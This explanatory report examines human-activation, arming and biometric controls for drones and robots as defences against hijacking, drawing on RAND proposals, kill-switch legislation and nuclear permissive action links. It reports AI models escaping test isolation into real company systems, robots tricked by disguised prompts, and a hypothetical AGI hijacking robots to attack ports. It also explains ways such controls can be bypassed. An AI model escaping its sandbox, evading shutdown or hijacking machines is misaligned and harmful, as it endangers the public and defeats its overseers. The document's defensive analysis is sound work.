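# Requiring human activation and biometric authorisation for drones and robots as a defence against hostile AI control

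## The threat and the parts of a human-activation control

A human-activation control is a design feature that keeps a drone or robot from starting, taking new software or carrying out certain acts until a person does something physical, such as turning a key or pressing a finger to a sensor. Engineers have long built such controls into nuclear weapons, factory machines and a few firearms, mostly to prevent accidents and unauthorised use. Some policy researchers now suggest also using them to defend against *hijacking*, which means taking control of a machine from its rightful operator. The hijacker may be a person, an AI system, or a person using an AI system.

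The value of a human-activation control depends on whether it can withstand a determined attacker and whether it still works after somebody automates the human's part. The danger of automation is easy to overlook. People buy robots to save labour, so they will always have a reason to get rid of a control that requires a little labour at every start.

### Hijacking machines that already exist

Building thousands of robots would be expensive and hard to hide. Hijacking avoids both problems, because other people have already bought the machines and put them to work. Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of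 almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics, a class that includes delivery. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, estimates that American hobbyists had about 1.6 million small drones in active use in 2025, with a low estimate of 0.41 million and a high estimate of 1.93 million.

Not all of these would be worth hijacking. A factory arm bolted to the floor threatens only the people and goods within its reach, while a drone or a delivery robot can travel to a target. Humanoid robots could in principle do the widest range of damage, but they are still rare. Manufacturers sold about 7,000 full-size ones in 2025.

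Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) argue in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the US policy research organisation RAND, that an attacker might take command of many robots by exploiting a weakness they share, for purposes ranging from stalking one person to wrecking a port. Much of their concern is with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. AGI would let an attacker break into more machines and direct each of them more cleverly. But the underlying weakness is in the connection between a machine and whatever sends it orders, and people have already found ways to exploit that connection without AGI.

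In February 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer a new DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a game controller. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the digital token that proved he owned that one device. The servers accepted the token as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could see through their cameras, switch on their microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. According to the technology site TechRadar, he could also drive them. Azdoufal reported the flaw, and DJI said it was fixing it.

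Azdoufal did not need to attack the vacuums one by one, because each took commands from a server that misidentified who was sending them. Requiring a physical step on each machine is meant to prevent this kind of attack. Software can send the same command to 7,000 vacuums as easily as to one, but if someone must press a button on each vacuum before its wheels will turn, the hijacker needs a person in each of 7,000 homes. A start button does not protect the household's privacy, however, if the cameras work while the vacuum is in standby.

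A human directed that episode. In July 2026, however, AI models that OpenAI was testing got past their isolation controls and entered systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and describes dangerous actions "that no human directed". Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models used an internet connection left open by mistake, mostly took what they found to be part of a simulation, and made no deliberate attempt to escape.

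Neither account mentions a robot. The incidents are evidence that AI agents can end up inside systems where nobody meant them to be, and the vacuum case is evidence that whoever gets into the right system may gain access to thousands of machines. An AI agent that hijacks robots on its own initiative would combine the two. This is still a forecast, but it is less speculative than it was in 2025.

### Four places to require a person

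A designer can require human action at several points in a machine's working life, and people who discuss "human control" of robots often mean different points.

The earliest is *activation*, the step that gives a machine power or takes it out of standby. A robot that nobody has activated cannot move, and one without power cannot receive commands either. Drones stored with their batteries out are about as safe from remote hijacking as drones can be. But requiring activation protects a machine only until somebody activates it, and a delivery robot that goes out at six in the morning may stay on until night, leaving it without this protection for most of the day.

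*Arming* comes after power-on and lets the machine drive its motors or use a weapon. A drone on a workbench may have its camera, radio and computer running, but its propellers cannot turn until someone arms it. The operator can check the machine, load a route and find a signal without the propellers injuring anyone. Arming also limits the time when a hijacker could move the machine or use its weapon to the period when it is meant to move. It does little to prevent spying, since the sensors may already be on.

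*Authorisation* is permission from an entitled person, and it can cover a given machine, a task or a single act. A supervisor might authorise a robot for the day, for one delivery to one address, or for one act within that delivery, such as opening the lid. The narrower the permission, the less a hijacker can do with it, but narrower permissions need more people to give them. A company with a thousand robots each making ten deliveries a day would need people to approve ten thousand deliveries. At half a minute each, the approvals would take more than eighty hours of work every day. Permissions also need to expire, because otherwise a hijacker who arrives on Friday can use one that a supervisor gave on Monday.

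The remaining point is a change to the machine's software, including its *firmware*, the software stored in a device that runs its hardware. Vermeer and colleagues suggest, for example, a rule that AGI may not build or download the programs that control robots unless a human directly authorises and supervises it. If a program checks whether anyone has armed the machine or authorised its task, an attacker who can replace the program can remove the check. Guarding every start therefore gives little protection if updates are left open. Strict control over updates is also not enough by itself. It would not have helped the owners of the DJI vacuums, because Azdoufal did not need to change any software in them.

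### Presence, identity and intent

Suppose a company keeps thirty delivery robots in a depot, and each has a button that somebody must press before it can leave. One night a hijacker gets into the company's dispatch server and changes one robot's destination. In the morning a worker walks along the row, sees a blinking light on each robot and presses its button. All the robots leave, including the one with the false address.

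The button worked as its designers intended. It established *presence*, meaning that some human was standing next to the robot and pressed the button. This is useful because the hijacker could not have sent the robot out of an empty depot.

The button could not establish *identity*, or which person pressed it. It could have been a cleaner, a child, or a courier whom the hijacker had paid $20 online to press it. The button also could not establish *intent*, or whether the person understood what the robot was about to do and meant it to happen. The worker meant to start the morning's deliveries, and only the hijacker, who was never in the building, meant to send a robot to the false address.

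A fingerprint reader in place of the button would usually stop the cleaner, the child and the courier from activating a robot, though it will sometimes admit the wrong person and refuse the right one. This is *biometric authorisation*, permission given by matching a body feature to a stored record. It does not protect against the false address. The authorised worker walks along the row and gives thirty fingerprints, and the hijacked robot leaves with valid permission from a named employee. If anything, the company is worse off afterwards, because its records show that the employee approved the run.

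For an approval to show what the worker intends, the control has to tell the worker what they are permitting, including the destination and the load. The worker needs to read this request on a *trusted device*, one that the AI or attacker cannot operate, because a hijacker who controls the robot's software could make the robot's own screen show the right address while the robot prepares to drive to the wrong one. The approval also has to be tied to the request shown on the trusted device, so that nobody can attach it to a different trip afterwards. Even then, a worker who has approved twenty-nine ordinary addresses is unlikely to give the thirtieth much thought, and the depot's sensors cannot detect whether the worker has considered it.

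A button press may not even prove that a person is present, since a motor can press a button too. If the company decides that walking along the row every morning wastes a worker's time, it can install a device to press the buttons, or have another robot do it, and the delivery robots will still start. A hijacker who takes over the pressing device can then start every robot in the depot.

### A button and a switch

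Two activation buttons can look identical and give very different protection. Pressing the first kind sends a signal to the robot's computer, where a program reads it and turns on the motors if its code allows it. The motors are already connected to the battery through electronics that the program controls, so only an instruction to wait keeps them still. A hijacker who has taken over the program can delete that instruction, and the robot will then drive off without anyone pressing the button.

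The second kind is a switch in the *power path*, the circuit that carries energy to the motors. While the switch is open, no current reaches the motors, whatever commands the program issues. Someone has to move a piece of metal to close it. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *AI is interacting with the real world* refers to this kind of control when it calls for "hardware-enforced limits and mechanical overrides" that work independently of an AI's decisions.

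Large motors draw heavy currents, so designers often use a small switch to operate a larger one electrically. If the robot's computer can also close the larger switch, software can bypass the small one, and the design protects no better than the first button. A switch also doesn't verify who closes it. A power-path switch strongly protects a machine that is off, but once a person closes it, the motors respond to a hijacker's commands just as they do to the owner's. The switch then protects the machine only if somebody is close enough to open it again.

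### Starting and stopping

Much of the public debate about rogue AI concerns how to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require the companies that build the most advanced AI models to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). The bill applies to AI models and would not require a switch on robots. Shutting down AI is harder than the phrase "kill switch" suggests, because powerful AI systems run across many computers and no single switch turns them off, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Axios also describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that would not run without a valid authorisation.

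Like the chip proposal, a human-activation control keeps the machine inactive until a person gives it permission to start. If people only have the power to stop a robot, it runs until somebody intervenes. That person has to notice the problem, decide to act and get the command through before the harm is done, so a hijacker can win by acting quickly or blocking the command. Blocking messages doesn't help the hijacker when the robot needs permission to start, because it stays inactive without one. The hijacker has to obtain or forge a permission, which is usually harder.

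Requiring permission to start means that people must approve every harmless start in order to block the rare dangerous one, whereas a stop button takes up almost nobody's time on an ordinary day. Permission to start also doesn't protect against a hijacking halfway through a delivery, so a robot that works among people needs both controls. But if the stop command is sent by radio, a hijacker who captures it can halt every machine that obeys it. Vermeer and colleagues include disabled self-driving cars blocking the roads among the attacks they fear.

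### When the control breaks

Fingerprint readers get dirty, keys snap and networks go down, so a designer has to decide in advance whether the machine will still run when its activation control fails. This choice largely determines how useful the control is against an attacker. If the machine still runs, an attacker who cannot get past the control can try to break it instead. If the machine stays off, breaking the control only keeps the owner from using it, though that can be serious. Firefighters may need a drone that won't start because of a faulty sensor, and after this happens once or twice they may well ask someone to disable the sensor permanently.

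The argument so far favours keeping a machine off, but it applies only to machines that are already off. Shutting down a running machine can be dangerous. A care robot that loses power while lifting a patient may drop the patient. A delivery robot can usually stop where it is, but a drone that cuts its motors falls. Vermeer and colleagues therefore propose that a malfunctioning robot should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, then go to a safe place and shut down there. For a drone with nowhere to land, the safe place may be somewhere it can crash without killing anyone. A control can therefore reasonably keep a drone off before take-off but, once it is flying, keep its motors running at least until it is on the ground. But software has to steer the drone to a safe place, and in a hijacking the hijacker may control that software.

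## Proposals for a human step between AI and robots

In September 2025, Vermeer and colleagues at RAND offered US policymakers a list of example rules for keeping AI systems from taking over robots. These appear to be the most detailed proposals for doing so. Some of the rules would require a person or a cable between an AI system and a robot. None would require a person to start each robot, and none mentions fingerprints or faces. Lawmakers, regulators and essayists have proposed other controls, mostly for stopping machines or AI models.

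### The port scenario

Vermeer and colleagues fear that millions of robots could be "one software update or hack away" from serving an adversary. They compare a hijacked robot to a disloyal employee. Fences and locks don't help because its owner has already let it into the house or the refinery. Malicious instructions could be enough to hijack a robot without changing its software. In the Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, a researcher reports working with US colleagues to make a range of AI-controlled robots do hazardous things using only text prompts. The robots refused openly violent commands but accepted disguised ones.

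RAND's worst case is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach by a hostile state or by an AGI with goals its makers never intended. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas storage tanks in the area. Other vehicles block the highways to keep emergency services out, and autonomous locomotives block the railway. The attack endangers the 1 million people who live or work nearby, damages a significant part of the country's petroleum refining and disrupts a third of its container shipping. Repairs might be slow because, if robots have taken over such work, too few trained people may be left to do it.

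A delivery robot cannot obtain those explosives or load them itself, so a person has to. At present this human step exists without any law requiring it. It would disappear if robots could do the loading, which is one reason the RAND researchers worry most about machines that combine mobility, dexterous hands and a computer able to run AGI. They suggest that governments could ban operations in which machines make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials with no people involved at any stage.

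### Design, security and law

The RAND researchers arrange their defences in a three-layer pyramid. The base is safe design, which includes human monitoring at the crucial points of any hazardous operation. They also want designers to leave out whatever a robot doesn't need for its job, such as extra sensors, arms, speed or computing power, because a hijacker can do much less with a robot vacuum cleaner than with a humanoid.

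The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is law, including manufacturer liability, compulsory standards, bans on the riskiest combinations of features, and keep-out zones around vulnerable sites. These zones only work on robots that comply with them.

The top layer depends on the two below it. A legislature can allow only authorised people to command a robot, but the law won't stop a hijacker unless engineers have built the robot to verify who is commanding it.

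### Approving a robot's software

Two of RAND's example rules cover the controller, the software that directs a robot's behaviour. The first would keep AGI out of controllers, so that robots ran on narrower AI specialised for navigation and their particular task. Because AGI could still produce that narrower AI, the second would forbid AGI to build or download a controller without direct human authorisation and supervision.

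Having a person approve each update requires far fewer decisions than having one approve each start. A company that sends a million robots one update a month needs twelve approvals a year, and can spend days on each. Approving every start would take a million decisions a day, even if each robot started only once a day.

But the approver has to understand what they are approving, because one mistaken approval affects a million robots. If the controller is a trained neural network, it consists largely of numbers that nobody can read as instructions, so the approver must rely on tests. If an AI system also wrote the tests and summarised the results, the signature shows little more than that an authorised person signed.

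A legal requirement for human approval would not by itself stop an AGI that has broken into a manufacturer's servers. The robot itself has to reject software that nobody has approved, for example by checking for a digital signature made with a key that a person keeps offline. Vermeer and colleagues do not specify the mechanism.

### Updates by cable

Another RAND rule would let robots take software updates only while at rest and physically wired to an authorised charging station. The researchers expect this to ensure that robots get regular updates, including urgent security fixes, to prevent updates from causing faults in the middle of a task, and to give outsiders fewer chances to insert malicious software.

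RAND's rule requires updates to go through a cable, but it doesn't require a human step. Robot vacuums already drive themselves to their docks, and a robot that does so could take an update with nobody in the building. The charging station would most likely get the update from the manufacturer's servers, so a hijacker who controls those servers could reach every robot through its authorised station. The rule stops an attacker with a radio in the car park but doesn't protect the servers, which are a more valuable target. A manufacturer could add a human step by making the station hold each update until someone turns a key.

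A key would not help either if the manufacturer were the adversary. The RAND researchers worry that Chinese firms may become the main suppliers of important robots to the United States, which could give China opportunities for spying and sabotage. A malicious update from the manufacturer would arrive by cable, at an authorised station, with a valid signature. Someone independent of the manufacturer would have to examine the software before it was installed to catch the problem.

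### Banning radio links while requiring them

RAND's list also includes a ban on wireless reception by mobile robots, driverless vehicles and drones, to prevent hijacking while they work. The ban would exempt an encrypted channel to an authorised human controller. Passengers in a driverless car could still go online, provided their connection was separate from the vehicle's systems.

Other rules on the list would require radio receivers. People would need a secure wireless link to steer robots away from danger, much as air traffic controllers direct pilots. Robots would also need to receive signals to keep away from a site and commands to shut down safely. A robot that followed the whole list would carry several receivers, so the ban in effect restricts who may send commands. Its value depends on the robot, or the server behind it, recognising the right sender, which DJI's servers failed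 to do for its vacuums.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research laboratory for robot safety, describe the same dilemma in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Shutting down a fleet that has no network connection may mean visiting warehouses, hospitals and people's homes, but a permanent connection exposes the fleet to attack and reduces its users' privacy.

One compromise is a receiver that can only stop the robot and is wired into its power path, separate from the main computer. A hijacker who took control of these receivers could halt the fleet but not drive it. This design suits a warehouse cart much better than a drone in flight.

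Another option is to reverse the signal, so that the robot runs only while it keeps receiving permission. Jamming the signal then stops the robot instead of preventing anyone from stopping it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong discusses this in reply to Deshapriya's *Safeguarding Humanity*, a post proposing that every robot contain an unalterable chip through which its owner or manufacturer could shut it off. The commenter points out that such robots would fail wherever reception is poor, and that attackers might imitate the signal. Cryptography makes imitation harder, but leaks become more likely if many people hold the keys, and if only a few do, an attacker has fewer people to trick or disable.

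A radio ban would also push manufacturers to put more computing power in robots. Many AI models are too large for a small machine, so a robot that can't reach a data centre must carry a smaller model or a bigger computer. But Vermeer and colleagues list a computer large enough for AGI among the features they most want to restrict. They propose running only narrow AI on board. Narrow AI may be enough for a crop-spraying drone, but people who buy a household humanoid will probably want one that can do whatever they ask.

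### RAND's own doubts

The RAND researchers find few rules, if any, that governments could adopt to reduce the danger from hijacked robots in every setting without an economic sacrifice, because the abilities that make a robot useful to its owner also make it useful to a hijacker. They consider broad bans neither desirable nor feasible, except in the most sensitive cases.

They also expect enforcement to be difficult. Malicious builders may ignore the rules, and legitimate companies may follow the wording of a ban while defeating its aim. There may also be too many robots to inspect.

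If most legal robots were hard to hijack, an attacker would have to build their own, so the rules would do some good even if malicious builders ignored them. Companies that comply only on paper are a bigger hijacking risk, because their robots end up in warehouses and homes by the million. Such a company could meet a requirement for "direct human authorisation" by paying a clerk to click "approve" all day.

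### Who asks for biometric start-up?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to defend against AI by requiring a fingerprint or face scan before a robot starts. The nearest ideas come from forum posts and essays. Deshapriya wants a way to cut robots off. *A Conclusive Model for AI Limitation and Human Control*, another forum post, proposes that human experts log in from a single physical location to authorise an AI's emergency powers for 24 hours at a time.

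Engineers have combined biometrics with drones for purposes other than defence against hostile AI. *Securing a UAV Using Individual Characteristics From an EEG Signal* (2017) describes using an operator's brain signals to encrypt the link between a drone and its ground station, as protection against ordinary cyberattacks.

Salih, Chaabeni and Aït Oufroukh (2026), in *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control*, wanted to keep bystanders from accidentally steering an indoor drone. Their system obeys hand gestures only after the drone's camera has recognised an enrolled operator's face. On still images, the error rate was 0.32% at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections were equally common. In flight, the system rejected the rightful operator in 7.3% of video frames at the same threshold, because the drone's pictures were worse. The team then chose a stricter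 threshold because they considered admitting the wrong person worse than making the operator repeat a gesture. With that setting, the finished system rejected the operator in 19.3% of frames.

The system also did not check that the hand and the face belonged to the same person. The researchers write that the gate "establishes operator presence rather than command provenance". The face check ran on the PC that sent the drone its commands, so an AI system in control of that PC could have skipped it. These gaps are acceptable in a device meant to ignore bystanders, but a defence against hijacking would need a different design.

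### China's locked drones

From 1 May 2026, a mandatory Chinese national standard requires civil drones to be inoperable until someone has registered and activated them, according to Xinhua's *China announces two mandatory national standards for civil drones* (2025). Activation is a one-time unlocking, separate from switching the drone on each day. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Registration and activation requirements for civil unmanned aircraft* (2025), the manufacturer's computer system must check the owner's status with the official registry and report the activation. Police, customs and emergency service drones are exempt. Owners of older drones have 12 months to comply, according to Caixin Global's *China Mandates Real-Name Registration for Drones to Curb Illegal Flights* (2025).

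The regulators wanted to control who may fly drones and to know who is flying them. They did not state hijacking as a concern, and the standard offers little protection against it. A drone stays unlocked after its owner unlocks it, so someone who hijacks it a month later doesn't have to unlock it again. Unlocking also relies on messages between servers, so it doesn't show that anyone is beside the drone.

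The standard is relevant to RAND's doubts about enforcement. A government can make manufacturers sell machines that are locked by default, at least where it controls the market. DJI's *China Compliance Sample* (2024), a guide for software developers, already warned that newly bought drones in mainland China would not take off normally without registration data.

### Starting 10,000 robots by hand

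A rule that a person must start every robot every day would be much stricter. Suppose a company has 10,000 delivery robots and a worker needs 20 seconds to start each one. Starting them all would take about 56 person-hours a day, or seven people working eight-hour shifts, not counting time spent walking between robots.

If each robot in a fleet of 10,000 runs for 16 hours a day, with start times spread evenly around the clock, about 6,700 are on at any moment. The start-up rule does not stop a hijacker from using these. It keeps the other 3,300 out of the attack, but 6,700 may be enough for the attack to succeed. If the whole fleet works the same 16 hours, a hijacker can wait until midday, when all 10,000 are on.

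Nor would the rule stop a malicious update that reached the robots while they charged, because the workers would start them as usual.

The company could make each permission expire after an hour. A hijacked robot would then stop within an hour, if its software couldn't extend the permission and nobody renewed it by mistake. But the workers would have to give 160,000 permissions a day, which would take about 890 person-hours, or 111 full shifts, and few companies would pay for that.

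### Putting a machine in the person's place

One response is to have another machine check the robot. *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots* (Glaser, Bodrova and Silver, 2026) describes a device that sits between a robot's AI and its motors. Instead of sending commands straight to the motors, as is usual, the AI in this Princeton design sends them over a one-way link to the box, which checks them against safety rules and may change them before passing them on. The box never receives the user's request, so a user can't word a request to make it ignore its rules, as people have done with robots' own AI.

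When the box can't determine whether an action is safe, it can order a physical test. The team demonstrated this with the robot dog Spot and an instruction to put a metal cube in a shipping container. The cube might be harmless aluminium or uranium, and a scale or Geiger counter can help determine which. The box drops the command if the action is unsafe or the box can't verify it. Part of the method also prompts a person for help when too many interpretations of an instruction remain possible.

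Such a box works all day, including the 16 hours when a start button is useless, and refers only difficult cases to people. However, it checks whether an act is dangerous, and a hijacked robot on its way to a false address may do nothing that looks dangerous until it arrives. The box must also be out of the robot's reach. Alt and colleagues warn that robots with access to their own hardware could remove their guardrails.

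### Power to stop an AI model

US lawmakers have concentrated on shutting down AI systems. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, includes a shutdown duty for systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company behind them offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These include an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally killing at least ten people or causing $100 million in damage. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

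These powers take effect late, and in the port scenario the storage tanks might be on fire before the Secretary had made a determination. A shutdown order also works best against an AI system that runs on its company's own servers. If the hijacker used a different model, or the robots ran copies of the model on their own computers, the robots could keep operating. The bill's definition of an AI system includes hardware that "operates autonomously" by means of AI, so it might cover some robots, but even then the company would only have to be able to stop them.

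Requiring permission before starting a machine would apply whether or not the government had noticed an incident. But it would burden every owner, not just a few very large companies as the bill would.

The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test of an unreleased model (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). It might therefore not have applied to that breach. The bill was still in committee in late November, though Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the session ended.

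In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that kill-switch proposals do not make clear who would give the order, what it would turn off or when it would be justified. The bill names the official who would give the order but is vaguer about how much to shut down, specifying only that the action be proportionate to the incident.

Few rules cover robots themselves, and these also tend to focus on stopping the machines. The US consumer product regulator has not finalised a mandatory standard for AI-enabled consumer robots, according to AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*. In California, San Mateo County approved requirements for commercial humanoid robots that include permits and an emergency kill switch, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026). An official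 who grants a permit is not approving each start. Stan's *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (2026) describes a Chinese draft standard that calls for tamper-proof identity numbers and a one-click switch for turning off a humanoid's emotional behaviour.

### Weapons that need a person on site

The case for a human step is stronger when the machine carries a weapon. The online essay *If you are worried about dangerous AI* argues that remotely controlled weapons are as dangerous as autonomous ones, because an AI system that was very good at hacking could take over either just as easily. Campaigns against autonomous weapons, by contrast, usually object to machines that choose their own targets and treat a remotely controlled drone as being under human control. The essay proposes that only people at the site should be able to drop bombs or fire weapons, since a pilot would hopefully refuse to bomb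 their own parliament, even on plausible orders.

The author wants a treaty banning both kinds of weapon. If that proves unrealistic, the author argues that armed forces should at least keep few remotely controlled weapons, examine purchases of them more closely, and have people arm them by hand under a chain of command that is as hard to hack as possible. Butler goes further in *Embodied AI is the red line we cannot cross* (2025), proposing a treaty to keep AI out of robot bodies, aircraft and vehicles altogether.

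The claim that remotely controlled and autonomous weapons are equally dangerous goes too far. A remotely controlled weapon needs an open link while it operates, and an autonomous one may not, so the autonomous weapon could be harder to hijack in flight, but it can also attack the wrong target without being hijacked. The essay is still right on its main point, that a human operator a thousand kilometres away gives no protection once someone else is sending the commands.

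A person on site is harder to bypass, though a hijacker can still deceive them. A pilot who would refuse to bomb parliament might well bomb a building that a forged order described as an enemy depot. Alt and colleagues give a different reason for keeping soldiers involved, which is that a coup currently needs many of them to cooperate. With automated forces, far fewer people could refuse.

How well the rule works also depends on the weapon. An artillery crew stands beside its gun and can approve every shot. An armed drone has nobody on board when it releases a missile, so requiring a person on site would in effect abolish armed drones, which the author acknowledges both sides in Ukraine use. Arming by hand is easier for armies to accept, but if a ground crew arms the missile before take-off, the drone may fly for hours with a live weapon and an open radio link. The author would make remote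 operation harder for more destructive weapons and never allow it for nuclear weapons.

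## Nuclear weapons: codes and two-person control

American nuclear weapons have the most demanding human-authorisation controls ever built. Much about them is secret, but declassified papers and engineers' own histories describe how the controls work and how the people who had to work under them reacted.

Early nuclear weapons could not produce a nuclear explosion until a person assembled them. Crews kept a capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb and inserted it at the last moment, often in the aircraft on the way to the target. Plummer and Greenwood, in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in safety, because no nuclear weapon existed until somebody put the parts together. When a bomber carrying a bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, a nuclear explosion was impossible because the capsule was not in the bomb.

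In the late 1950s the Air Force wanted bombers ready to leave at short notice, so it loaded some with bombs that had a mechanism to insert the capsule automatically in flight. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls that nobody told the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of developing the weapons. Newer weapons, which entered service from 1957, had the nuclear material sealed inside, so they had no capsule to insert. Relying on a person to insert the capsule had lasted little more than a decade, and engineers had to find a replacement for that step.

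### Kennedy's order

By 1960 the United States was stationing nuclear weapons across Europe, some of them on the aircraft and missiles of its NATO allies. Members of Congress who toured the sites that December doubted that American custodians really controlled the weapons. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them. He had recently seen a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses. Sandia National Laboratories had invented it to prevent accidents with demolition charges, and Agnew realised that it could also keep an ally from using an American bomb.

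President Kennedy stopped further shipments to the allies until plans for such locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a disturbed person might fire one. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. The locks became known as *permissive action links*.

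The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which contains the order, includes a memo in which Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims for a lock, in increasing order of difficulty: stopping a single deranged person, satisfying legal and political requirements for American control, preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle, and making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably be decisive against a deranged individual and would deter troops. It could not fully achieve the last aim, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Equipping all the weapons involved would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

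The order left one gap, the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon that three soldiers could fire from a jeep. It was too small to carry a lock, according to a National Security Archive article republished by OpEdNews. It had a range of 2.4 miles and would have been used close to the enemy. The Army kept it in West Germany until 1967, although officials worried about unauthorised firing.

### The lock and the people who tried to pick it

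Wiesner's programme included two kinds of lock. Some bombs, short-range missiles and artillery shells got a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, which the weapon needed to work. Other bombs and the longer-range missiles got an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. This second kind resembles a switch in a robot's power path. It sits in the warhead's arming circuit and is normally open, so electrical arming signals can't get through until someone supplies the number.

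Later permissive action links are electronic. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, describes links that need two different codes at nearly the same time, so that one person can't unlock the weapon alone. According to public accounts of the later models, the weapon also disables itself after too many wrong codes, though the exact behaviour is secret. Without such a limit, a thief with enough time could try every code.

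Sandia also employed people to attack its own locks. The National Security Agency spent about two weeks trying to find the code of an early prototype and failed. A Sandia engineer, John Kane, then worked out how to find it from the noise the switch made. Kane belonged to the same division as the switch's inventor, but the laboratory later set up a separate group for this work. In a talk, the computer security researcher Bellovin (2004) quoted a weapons designer who thought bypassing a link should be about as hard as removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end.

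### Two people

The *two-person rule* requires two qualified people, each able to see what the other is doing, whenever anyone is near a nuclear weapon or its controls. If one officer in a thousand would fire a missile without orders, and the Air Force paired its officers at random, only one crew in a million would have two such officers. The real risk of an unauthorised launch would be higher, since one officer may persuade or threaten the other.

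Launching a Minuteman, the long-range missile that the United States keeps in underground silos, takes more than one crew. The missile must first receive a code that enables it. An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares this step to cocking a pistol. Crews then cast "launch votes". Maggelet (2019), who worked on permissive action links for the Air Force in Europe, writes in *US Nuclear Weapons Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* that a launch requires four officers in two separate control centres.

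The rule protects against a rogue officer but not against a convincing forgery, because four loyal officers who receive what looks like a genuine order will all turn their keys. The enabling code helps if it arrives with the order and the crews don't already have it, because a forger would also have to know the code.

### Telling an order from an accident

Codes and two-person crews protect against misuse by people, but engineers needed other safeguards for plane crashes and fires. American nuclear weapons were in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, though none caused even a partial nuclear explosion. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out. The parachute of one opened, much as it would have over a target. A safety device that waits for the conditions of an attack can therefore fail if an accident reproduces them. Fire can also char the insulation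 between wires, letting ordinary battery current reach a switch that was supposed to stay open.

Sandia's solution, developed from the late 1960s, encloses the parts needed for a nuclear explosion in a barrier against stray energy. Energy can pass through only at *strong links*, rugged mechanical devices that stay closed during a crash or fire. Sandia Lab News (2013) compares them to the doors of a vault. Each opens only for its own *unique signal*, a pattern of pulses that an accident is very unlikely to produce.

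The pattern often has 24 steps, each one of two kinds, giving nearly 17 million possible sequences. Designers also avoid patterns that resemble anything a damaged circuit might produce. Most strong links allow a single try. One wrong step jams the mechanism, so a faulty wire that keeps producing pulses can't eventually produce the right sequence. A weapon typically has two strong links of different types, because a fault that defeats one design may not defeat another.

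No barrier survives every fire, so engineers add *weak links*, parts that the weapon needs in order to explode and that fail early. A common one is the capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators. Its materials melt at a fairly low temperature, after which the weapon can't fire, even if the strong links fail later. This works best when the strong and weak links sit close together. In the first generation they were sometimes too far apart, and a local hot spot could have destroyed a strong link while the capacitor still worked.

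*The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (1992), a Sandia report, describes the unique signal as an unambiguous communication of the intent to detonate. The signal shows that someone sent it deliberately but not that they were authorised to, so the weapon also needs a permissive action link.

Sandia insisted on keeping the permissive action link separate from the safety device. Stevens explains that the link should unlock the arming circuit soon after a valid order arrives, so that the crew can get ready, while the safety device should not operate until as late as possible. A delivery robot could follow the same timing, with a supervisor authorising the trip while the robot is in its rack and a worker arming the motors only once it is at the door.

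### Always and never

The armed forces need nuclear weapons to always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Nuclear planners call this the *always/never* conflict, because a measure that helps meet one requirement usually makes the other harder to meet. A lock prevents unauthorised use, but an enemy who destroys the headquarters holding the codes may make the weapons unusable.

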